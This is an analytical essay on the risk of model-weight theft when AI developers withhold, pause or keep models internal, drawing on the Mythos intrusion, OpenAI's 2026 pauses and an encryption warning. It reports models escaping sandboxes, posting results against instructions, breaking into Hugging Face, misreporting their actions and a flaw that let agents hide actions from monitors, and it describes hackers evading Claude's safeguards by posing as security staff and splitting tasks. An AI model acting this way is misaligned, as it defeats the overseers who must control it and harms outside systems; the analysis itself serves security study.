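One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some legitimate access. The group combined that access with a guess about where Anthropic hosted the model, based on information from an earlier breach at another company. Its members said they were curious. They gave the model only simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

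Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the intruders had gone beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that the breach may also have exposed other proprietary Anthropic models. Jungco wrote in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the full scope was unclear while the investigation continued.

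Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's long late-August account of its security work, does not mention the April intrusion. Anthropic's reassurance therefore dates from the first days of the investigation, when it could say only that it had found nothing so far.

### What an attacker can get without stealing the weights

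A government that wants to use a released model seldom needs to steal it. In September 2025 Anthropic began to detect an espionage campaign in which hackers used the publicly available Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* reported that Anthropic thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. The hackers needed only accounts to use Claude, and they got around its safeguards by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm and splitting the attack into small tasks. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

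Rival developers can also distil a released model by training their own models on its answers. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly three million requests a day. These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the accusation.

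Withholding a model closes both routes to ordinary customers. Breaking into a partner's or vendor's account reopens the first, but it is a poor way to distil a model. Five intruders who each sent 100 requests a day would need more than 800 years to send 151 million. A program could send requests much faster, but the traffic would be conspicuous. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, 151 million answers would cost nearly $19 million at Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview, almost a fifth of the free usage it offered all its partners combined.

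| Route | What the attacker gets | Effect of withholding the model | What the developer can do once it notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an account | Answers, within the developer's safeguards and monitoring | Ends public sales, but partners, vendors and staff still have accounts | Close the account |
| Training on the answers | An imitation that the attacker owns | Makes it hard to collect enough answers | Stop further collection, but not recall the imitation |
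| Stealing the weights | The whole model, without safeguards or monitoring | None, unless the developer also moves or isolates the files | Secure the remaining copies, but not recall the stolen one |

An account in a restricted programme can be worth more to a thief than a public one. Anthropic says partners use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without the safeguards against cyberattacks that it builds into its public models. Someone who took over a partner's account might therefore get the capability Anthropic was trying to keep from the public, at least until the company noticed.

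A thief can also use stolen weights to generate training data. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* points out that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller models that are cheaper to run. The thief would still need enough chips to generate the training data, but only once. A shortage of chips would therefore limit the use of a stolen model less than it seems to, although the smaller models would probably lose some of the original's ability.

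### Why withholding can make theft more attractive

A model is more worth stealing when its developer withholds it, because the thief gains everything the model can do. Stealing a model that is on sale adds only what a customer can't already do with it.

The developer's announcement also helps the attacker choose a target. Anthropic revealed that it had the model, what the model could do and how it scored on tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that critics had accused the company of overhyping its technology, but an intelligence service did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims alone, because Mozilla said later in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

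When an attacker gets the model also matters, especially if it finds software flaws. He can exploit an unknown flaw until somebody repairs it, so the model is most useful to him while few defenders have anything like it. Once more defenders have similar models, they will find and repair many of the same flaws.

A rough formula brings these considerations together. Let V be the value to the attacker of running the model until he could get an equivalent some other way. Let f be the share of that value he could get without theft, and p the chance that an attempted theft succeeds. The expected gain from an attempt, before its costs, is then:

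p × (1 − f) × V

If a released model has a 20 percent chance of being stolen and a customer could get 70 percent of its value V, an attempt to steal it is worth 6 percent of V. If the developer withholds the model and nothing else changes, the customer's share falls to zero and the attempt is worth 20 percent of V, more than three times as much.

But withholding should also make theft harder, since the developer can disconnect systems it needed only for customers. If that halved the chance of success, an attempt would be worth 10 percent of V, which is still more than before. In this example, withholding makes theft less attractive only if it cuts the chance of success by more than 70 percent, which is also the share of the value that customers could get. Nobody has measured that share, or how much withholding reduces the chance of success, for a real model.

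Withholding a model probably affects attackers' incentives differently. A rival developer that wants a model's general programming skill can learn a lot from a public version, so withholding gives it a much stronger reason to steal. A hacker who wants help with attacks gets less from a public version with good safeguards. If he could get only 10 percent of the model's value from the public version, withholding the model would make theft less attractive to him if it cut the chance of a successful theft by more than 10 percent. But the 2025 campaign suggests that determined hackers could get more than that from public models despite the safeguards of the time.

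### How many ways in remained

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, but about 50 outside organisations had access to it through Anthropic's own service or those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at these companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen".

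Small risks add up across so many organisations. If each of 50 organisations had an independent 1 percent chance per month of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 40 percent a month. With 100 organisations, it would be about 63 percent. Intruders could use the model but would not get its weights, although serving the model through several cloud companies may mean storing the weights in more places.

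Lindner's explanation may not fit the intrusion. The reports trace it to a vendor, and Daily Sabah describes Anthropic's vendors as firms that help it develop models. If the group got in through one of those firms, it could have done so even if Anthropic had never started Project Glasswing. The weakness would then lie in how Anthropic built its models. Refusing to sell this model would not have removed that weakness, though shelving the model would have kept the group out.

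In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because it considered Mythos "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to move a stolen copy of the model out. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

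Most teams had met their targets by early summer. By then employees had been using the first version of the model for more than three months, starting about six weeks before the effort began. In its explanation, Anthropic also cites the model's capability and does not mention that the model was withheld. An equally capable model sold to the public might have needed the same protection.

### What the intrusion says about motive

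The intruders belonged to a forum devoted to unreleased models, so they were at least partly attracted by Mythos Preview's unreleased status. They would have had little reason to sneak into a model that anyone could buy. But they collected information on unreleased models in general, presumably including many that developers planned to release soon, so their interest in this one is weak evidence that a long or unusual withholding attracts more attackers.

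It is also unclear whether the group started looking because of the announcement. The group may have been looking since the earlier leak and found the model only when Anthropic opened it to partners.

Lindner said that if a random online forum had got into Mythos, China had already breached it, but he offered no evidence. A capable intelligence service could presumably have got the same access that a few enthusiasts got with a contractor's help. That doesn't show that one did, or that it could have taken the weights. The enthusiasts only had to reach a service built to answer requests, while stealing the weights would have required reaching the stored files and moving an enormous amount of data without being stopped.

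### Evidence that states wanted the model

Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic* reports that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and that Anthropic refused. This is the clearest sign of state interest in the model. The Chinese government made no formal request, but American officials thought the representative probably had its approval.

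By August, officials in Beijing feared that somebody would use models like Mythos against China, and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Their complaint suggests a defensive motive for theft. Anthropic's partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The Chinese government had no such help and had to assume that the American government could use the model to look for flaws in Chinese systems. It might want a copy to find those flaws first. This motive comes from sharing a withheld model selectively. If Anthropic had shelved the model, nobody would have used it against China, though the Chinese government might not have believed that.

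A more serious allegation came in June. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version with safeguards that Anthropic had released that week. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Its source was one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved, how it got in or how the White House knew.

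The public explanations for the order were different. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood this to be the reason, but notes that the order contained no details. The suspicion about China may have been another reason that officials preferred not to discuss, or the source may have been wrong. Even if the source was right, the allegation was of access to Mythos, which may have been no greater than the access the forum's members had.

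None of these reports describes a state trying to copy Mythos's weights. Anthropic's August account calls the model a likely target but reports no such attempt. The evidence about other unreleased models is no stronger. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that China has more to gain from unreleased models than from public ones, but the breaches it cites at AI companies involved design details and trade secrets.

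### How soon the exclusive capability spread

Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models in April, but only briefly. It had completed a simulated 32-step network attack run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and in May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it too. That was at most eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement and 14 weeks after its staff began using the model. Anthropic was no longer the only company whose model could carry out an attack of that length, though one shared result doesn't prove that the two models were equally good at hacking.

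In June Anthropic began selling much of what it had withheld. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Partners were to pay $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview once their free usage ran out. Customers could therefore buy most of the newer model's other abilities for 40 percent of the older one's price, although the government's order soon interrupted sales.

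Anthropic kept tighter control of the hacking ability. Fable 5 had safeguards against that use, and only selected partners could use Mythos 5. But in late June the US government allowed more than 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). That was about twice as many as Anthropic had started with in April. In October Anthropic let qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

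For China, the capability may have stayed exclusive for longer. A Chinese intelligence service gains little when a second American company matches Mythos if that company also restricts dangerous uses. It would care more about when Chinese developers could match the model. According to Ámbito, American officials had for years estimated that China was about six months behind, and some people in government and industry thought Mythos and GPT-5.5 had widened the gap to nine months or more.

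That estimate may have been too high. By the end of July, Moonshot AI had released a system that reportedly rivalled some of the best American models, though this doesn't mean it could match Mythos at hacking. American officials also suspected Chinese companies of distilling American models, which may partly explain why the gap narrowed.

These dates limit what a thief could have gained. If an operation had begun on 7 April, taken three months to reach the weights and needed another month to get the model running, the thief would have had Mythos Preview in early August, about two months after Anthropic released its successor. If China would otherwise have needed nine months from April to match the model, stealing it would have saved about five months.

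A spy facing such rapid progress would do better to seek lasting access to Anthropic's network and copy each new model. That changes if developers stop training together. If Anthropic alone had stopped in April, GPT-5.5 would still have matched Mythos Preview on the 32-step test in May. If all the leading American developers had stopped, Mythos Preview would have remained one of the best models until the halt ended or a foreign developer caught up. A joint halt would therefore give thieves longer to benefit from a single theft, so the companies taking part would need stronger security than one company pausing alone.

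## OpenAI's pauses of 2026 and the models it kept in internal use

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI repeatedly halted parts of its work on its most capable models because it did not trust how they behaved or feared what they could do. The halts lasted days or weeks, and during most of them the weights almost certainly stayed on systems that people and programs were still using. By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating a longer form of withholding, in which a company uses its strongest models internally but never releases them.

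### Two models withdrawn from staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. OpenAI had paused internal access to the model after limited use by staff revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that, in one case, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened. It later improved its safeguards and restored staff access.

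A day after that disclosure, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype and had now deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access.

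This pause came closer to shelving a model than any of OpenAI's others in 2026. Because the prototype's files are encrypted, a thief would need the key as well as the files. The strength of that protection depends on whether the files are offline, who holds the key and whether any older copies remain.

### What stopped in August and what carried on

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then examined each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but the halt began in July, according to the Los Angeles Times'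 *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that research and work on customer products continued, and described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

On 7 August OpenAI announced a separate halt. It could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter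 security requirements. It also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Activities that met the requirements continued. Eleven days later, OpenAI had still not moved many Astra workloads to more secure environments, and it was moving safety research first. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level and said it would release the model soon, initially limiting the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold.

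### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

About three weeks after the new requirements took effect, another research model escaped, using a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contact a public chatbot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

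OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, resuming RL training and internal use of its frontier models 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, probably an error for 20 September.

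The public learned of the restart on 23 October, so anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause started five days later than it did and lasted four weeks. They would have had little chance to plan a theft around the pause.

On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. In some tests it had misreported its own actions or gone beyond what it was authorised to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI still planned to use the underlying model for further reinforcement learning, although headlines said it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A model that misses that bar could presumably still be good enough for OpenAI's own staff.

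| Halt in 2026 | Kind of pause | Where the weights probably were |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model, disclosed 20 July | Internal use | On working systems, at least once staff got it back |
| Prototype from the Hugging Face attack, by 28 July | Close to shelving | In encrypted storage |
| RL on models intended for release, two weeks | Training | On working systems |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Some training and internal use, with release delayed | On working systems, where other Astra work continued |
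| Largest RL run, until 28 August | Training | On working systems |
| Most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use | On working systems, ready to resume |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from 28 September | Release | On working systems, for further training |

### Security designed to keep models in

OpenAI tightened its security mainly to stop its own models from breaking out. Many of the same measures hinder thieves, who also have to get data out of a closed network. On 7 August the company listed isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It gave no details of the weight protections, the item most directly aimed at theft. Encryption protects stored weights well, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, so encryption gives less protection to a model in daily use.

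By 18 August OpenAI had begun arranging its networks so that breaking into one workload would not by itself open a path to the internet. It had removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing access rights. It also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Detectors check a model's internal activity with every token it produces, and automated investigators then look for unauthorised access, data theft and other dangerous behaviour. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers.

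OpenAI aims to alert staff to a serious problem within 30 minutes of the system flagging it. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. Copying a two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but nearly four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. A response that takes an hour might therefore be quick enough only if something else limits how fast data can leave. The detectors monitor models, so they might catch an agent hijacked to steal the weights but miss an administrator copying the files by hand.

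OpenAI needed better monitoring. It learned of the Hugging Face attack only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The models were being tested without direct internet access, but they reached the internet through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. CyberScoop traced the earliest related activity to 8 May, when an agent in training tried to use Artifactory during a task that required internet access.

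During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. A human intruder who already had some access could presumably have used some of the same weaknesses. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

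In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found more weaknesses during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. None of these reports says that an agent reached model weights.

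### Years of warnings from staff

Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with senior leaders and the board. The story, carried by NDTV, was based largely on five people familiar with the matter. They said some employees came to think management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. The story followed the October arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

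The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. Staff also modified the sandboxes used to test models without always checking that the changes were secure.

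Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, raised similar fears in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker got into the company's internal discussions that year.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the shared repository does not contain the model weights or critical details of its models.

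If that is right, the staff's complaints are mostly about research secrets, and copying the repository would not give a thief a working model. The repository could still show someone planning to steal the weights how OpenAI's systems fit together, and someone who already had the weights could use its software to run them.

The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks.

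Security work competes with research for engineers and time. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that the leaders of AI companies could not give up speed for security. In August Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was about four months after Anthropic began its own company-wide security effort.

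The reassignment came in the same month as the pause in Astra work, so pausing may make it easier to free people for security work. But the Hugging Face attack could have prompted both decisions. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI said it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

### Why internal use leaves a model so exposed

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources. In the debate at the two companies, some people proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, while others questioned whether to train new models at all.

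Of the models a developer keeps entirely to itself, those in internal use are the most exposed to theft. Outsiders can't buy any of their abilities, so stealing one gains a thief as much as stealing a shelved model. But the developer can't lock the weights away, because its staff need them every day.

In the earlier worked example, ending sales without changing anything else raised the expected gain of an attempted theft from 6 to 20 percent of the model's value. If shelving the model then cut the chance of success from 20 to 2 percent, the expected gain would fall to 2 percent of the model's value.

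Ending sales also does little to reduce the risk from the researchers and engineers who work on the systems that hold the weights, and who are best placed to steal them. Each group of machines running the model needs a copy of the weights in memory. During RL training, a developer typically sends updated weights repeatedly to the machines where the model attempts its tasks. This makes large transfers routine, so an illicit one is harder to notice.

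Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the safeguards in public versions, so a thief who copied one would have no safeguards to remove. Transformer also raises the possibility that a malicious insider could get an AI system with internal access to send its own weights to a foreign government. As companies give AI agents more of their research, more programs legitimately operate near the weights. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months.

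The value of a stolen model also depends on how long its developer withholds it. OpenAI announced Astra's planned release less than a month after its August warning, so a thief who copied the model in between would soon have lost much of the advantage over paying customers. The thief would still have had an edge in hacking, because OpenAI restricted those functions. A model that a company never sells stays exclusive until someone else builds its equal, and the company may meanwhile use it to develop a better one.

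Internal use has some security advantages over selling a model. Customers can't distill the model, and the developer doesn't have to store the weights with cloud companies that serve it. The developer can also use the model to look for weaknesses in its own defences, as OpenAI did with its agents in September. These advantages are greatest when only a small team uses the model in an isolated environment. They shrink if most of the company relies on the model, or if the company sells products built on it, an option Mills also describes.

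An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. The reply was mainly about how models behave, but it also applies to theft, because refusing to sell a model doesn't reduce the number of employees who can access its weights.

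Outsiders have little way to check how widely a company uses such a model. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but the reports are private and the law sets no minimum safety standard. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, though the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

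### What the pauses can show about theft

Nobody has publicly tied a theft of weights to any of OpenAI's pauses, but the two main halts to training lasted only 25 days in total, so this is weak evidence about whether pausing raises the risk. Suppose a company normally faces a 10 percent chance per year of having its weights stolen. Over 25 days the chance would be about 0.7 percent, or about 1.4 percent if pausing doubled the risk. In either case, the most likely result is no theft, and a theft could also go undiscovered.

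The pauses also can't show what would happen if a company shelved its best model for a year. OpenAI kept working on Astra during the August halts and resumed using its frontier models after 11 days in September. Only the Hugging Face prototype went into encrypted storage, and OpenAI had newer models that a thief might have preferred.

The number of attempted thefts before, during and after each pause would be better evidence, since attempts are presumably much more common than successes. The companies hold whatever records exist. Ro Khanna asked five of them for data on every known attempt the day before OpenAI resumed training.

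## The encryption warning of December 2026: announcing a capability without releasing it

In the first week of December 2026, the American government warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use, but it did not describe the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had found them while testing unreleased models. The companies were keeping mathematical discoveries secret rather than a model's weights, but like a developer that pauses, they had to decide how much to tell the public about something they did not want anyone else to have.

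### From 30 November to 5 December

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without a secret key. RSA, which protects much of online banking, depends on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards that use different problems. Two of these standards use structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

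On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, one of which described a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind those two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

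Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes, said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. It called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

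The NSA also issued a joint statement that day with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three agencies said the same discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". They expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI capabilities eventually, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

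The tone differs partly because the audiences were different. The NSA addressed people who guard secrets that may matter for decades, and it counted future quantum computers as part of the threat. It warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The joint statement was for everyone else and assessed only the recent advances in AI.

Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call to change encryption. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing on "something" and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details yet (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*).

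The government had not named the companies that made the discoveries. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that an American official said only that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published. The Financial Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research, or at least to confine it to small teams working closely with the agency, according to Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

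On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the government had been referring to these discoveries and that they were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Both companies found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | Confirmed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
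| The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Confirmed by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| A discovery is new and valid | A named British official, quoted by the Financial Times |
| The NSA asked both companies to pause or confine this research | The Financial Times; the companies' statement does not mention it |
| An AI company has cracked 2,048-bit RSA | Rumour, with no public evidence |
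| Which systems are weak, and how practical an attack would be | Nobody has said publicly |

### What a rival could learn

Rivals learned from the warning that such weaknesses exist. Mathematicians can spend years looking for a flaw that isn't there, so knowing that somebody has found one makes the search more attractive. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. A rival might therefore decide to look for the weaknesses itself instead of stealing them. News that a company has an exceptional model helps a rival less, because the rival still needs the chips and staff to build its own.

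The companies also gave a rough idea of where to look by saying that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and that post-quantum standards do not share them. Those standards are meant to replace older methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so a rival would probably start with the older methods. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several methods, some widely used to secure websites and sign software. But as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken those methods, and it had not previously approved any of them for national security systems. The list is therefore weak evidence about what the companies found.

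By 5 December a rival also knew who had made the discoveries. A thief who could attack only one of five American developers, and had no idea which two held the secret, would choose a useful target 40 percent of the time. Once the two companies named themselves, he could do so every time. But rumours had already pointed to OpenAI and Anthropic, so their statement probably helped a well-informed thief less.

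OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Withholding the dates is sensible because a rival could match them to what it knew about each company's models and estimate how capable a model it would need to repeat the work.

A discovery can be much easier to carry away than a model. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted that thieves might target any code-breaking methods the companies find. Such a method might fit on a few pages, like Hall's description of implosion, so limits on outgoing data would do little to protect it. But a company can restrict a discovery to a few people more easily than it can restrict a model that much of its staff uses. The models also remain a target, since someone who copied one might be able to repeat the discovery and make others.

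### How much a warning should change a rival's mind

How much a rival learns from a warning depends on how often it would hear one when there was nothing behind it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has a certain capability. It expects a warning 90 percent of the time if the capability exists and 10 percent of the time if it does not, perhaps because of a mistake or exaggeration. After hearing a warning, the rival's belief should be:

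(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or about 69 percent

A theft attempt is worthless if there is nothing to steal, so its expected value rises in proportion to the rival's belief that the capability exists. Here that is an increase of about 3.5 times, if everything else stays the same. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success when the capability exists, its expected value rises from 4 percent of the capability's value to the thief before the warning to about 14 percent afterwards.

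Whether the warning leads to a theft attempt depends on what the attempt would cost. If it would cost 10 percent of the capability's value, the thief would attack only after the warning. If it would cost 3 percent, the thief would have attacked anyway. A warning should therefore matter most for expensive operations, such as the top-priority state operations that RAND calls OC5, and less for a hacking group that already targets every leading developer.

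The warning's effect also depends on what the rival already suspected. If it had already put the chance at 80 percent, the same warning would raise its estimate to 97 percent and the value of an attempt by only about a fifth. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, foreign intelligence services probably did not start from low suspicion in December, though they may still have known little about what that generation of models could do to encryption.

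Once rivals expect a developer to warn of dangerous discoveries, they also learn from its silence. With the numbers above, a rival that heard nothing would lower its estimate of the chance that the developer has made such a discovery from 20 percent to about 3 percent. A developer known for these warnings therefore gets some protection when it has made no dangerous discovery, but draws more attention when it has. If it never announced anything, rivals would learn nothing from its silence.

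A warning is also weaker evidence when the person giving it benefits from being believed. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reports that Anthropic's share price rose 15 percent amid the rumours. A rival might reasonably discount a company's hints about its own capabilities more than a joint statement by three government agencies that had consulted the companies.

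### What leaked before anyone announced anything

Anthropic shared its lattice findings privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Other researchers heard about the result after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that month.

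On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers at OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The next day he said he was "virtually certain" that the companies had results that would break some current cryptography, but that he did not know what they were. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that on 27 November he said he had specific information about a coming theoretical advance that would not endanger systems in use, and that the rumours he had heard about more dangerous findings were vaguer.

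Much of this turned out to be true. Anthropic published a theoretical advance three days later, and within another five days the two companies had confirmed that they were also keeping other weaknesses secret. The talk of fast factoring remains unsupported, and Aaronson himself said he was nearly certain only of something much weaker.

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, had heard rumours of possible breakthroughs in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE, a problem used in lattice cryptography, according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'*. The Ring-LWE rumour resembled Anthropic's published result. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses they have yet to disclose involve factoring or elliptic curves.

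Small actions also gave people clues. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of a new group of cryptographers that planned to review code-breaking discoveries, then said that his post was not an announcement. Hours later, an organiser of the MIT workshop changed the title of a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion", according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. People noticed the change, as Flyorov had noticed the missing physics papers, and speculated more.

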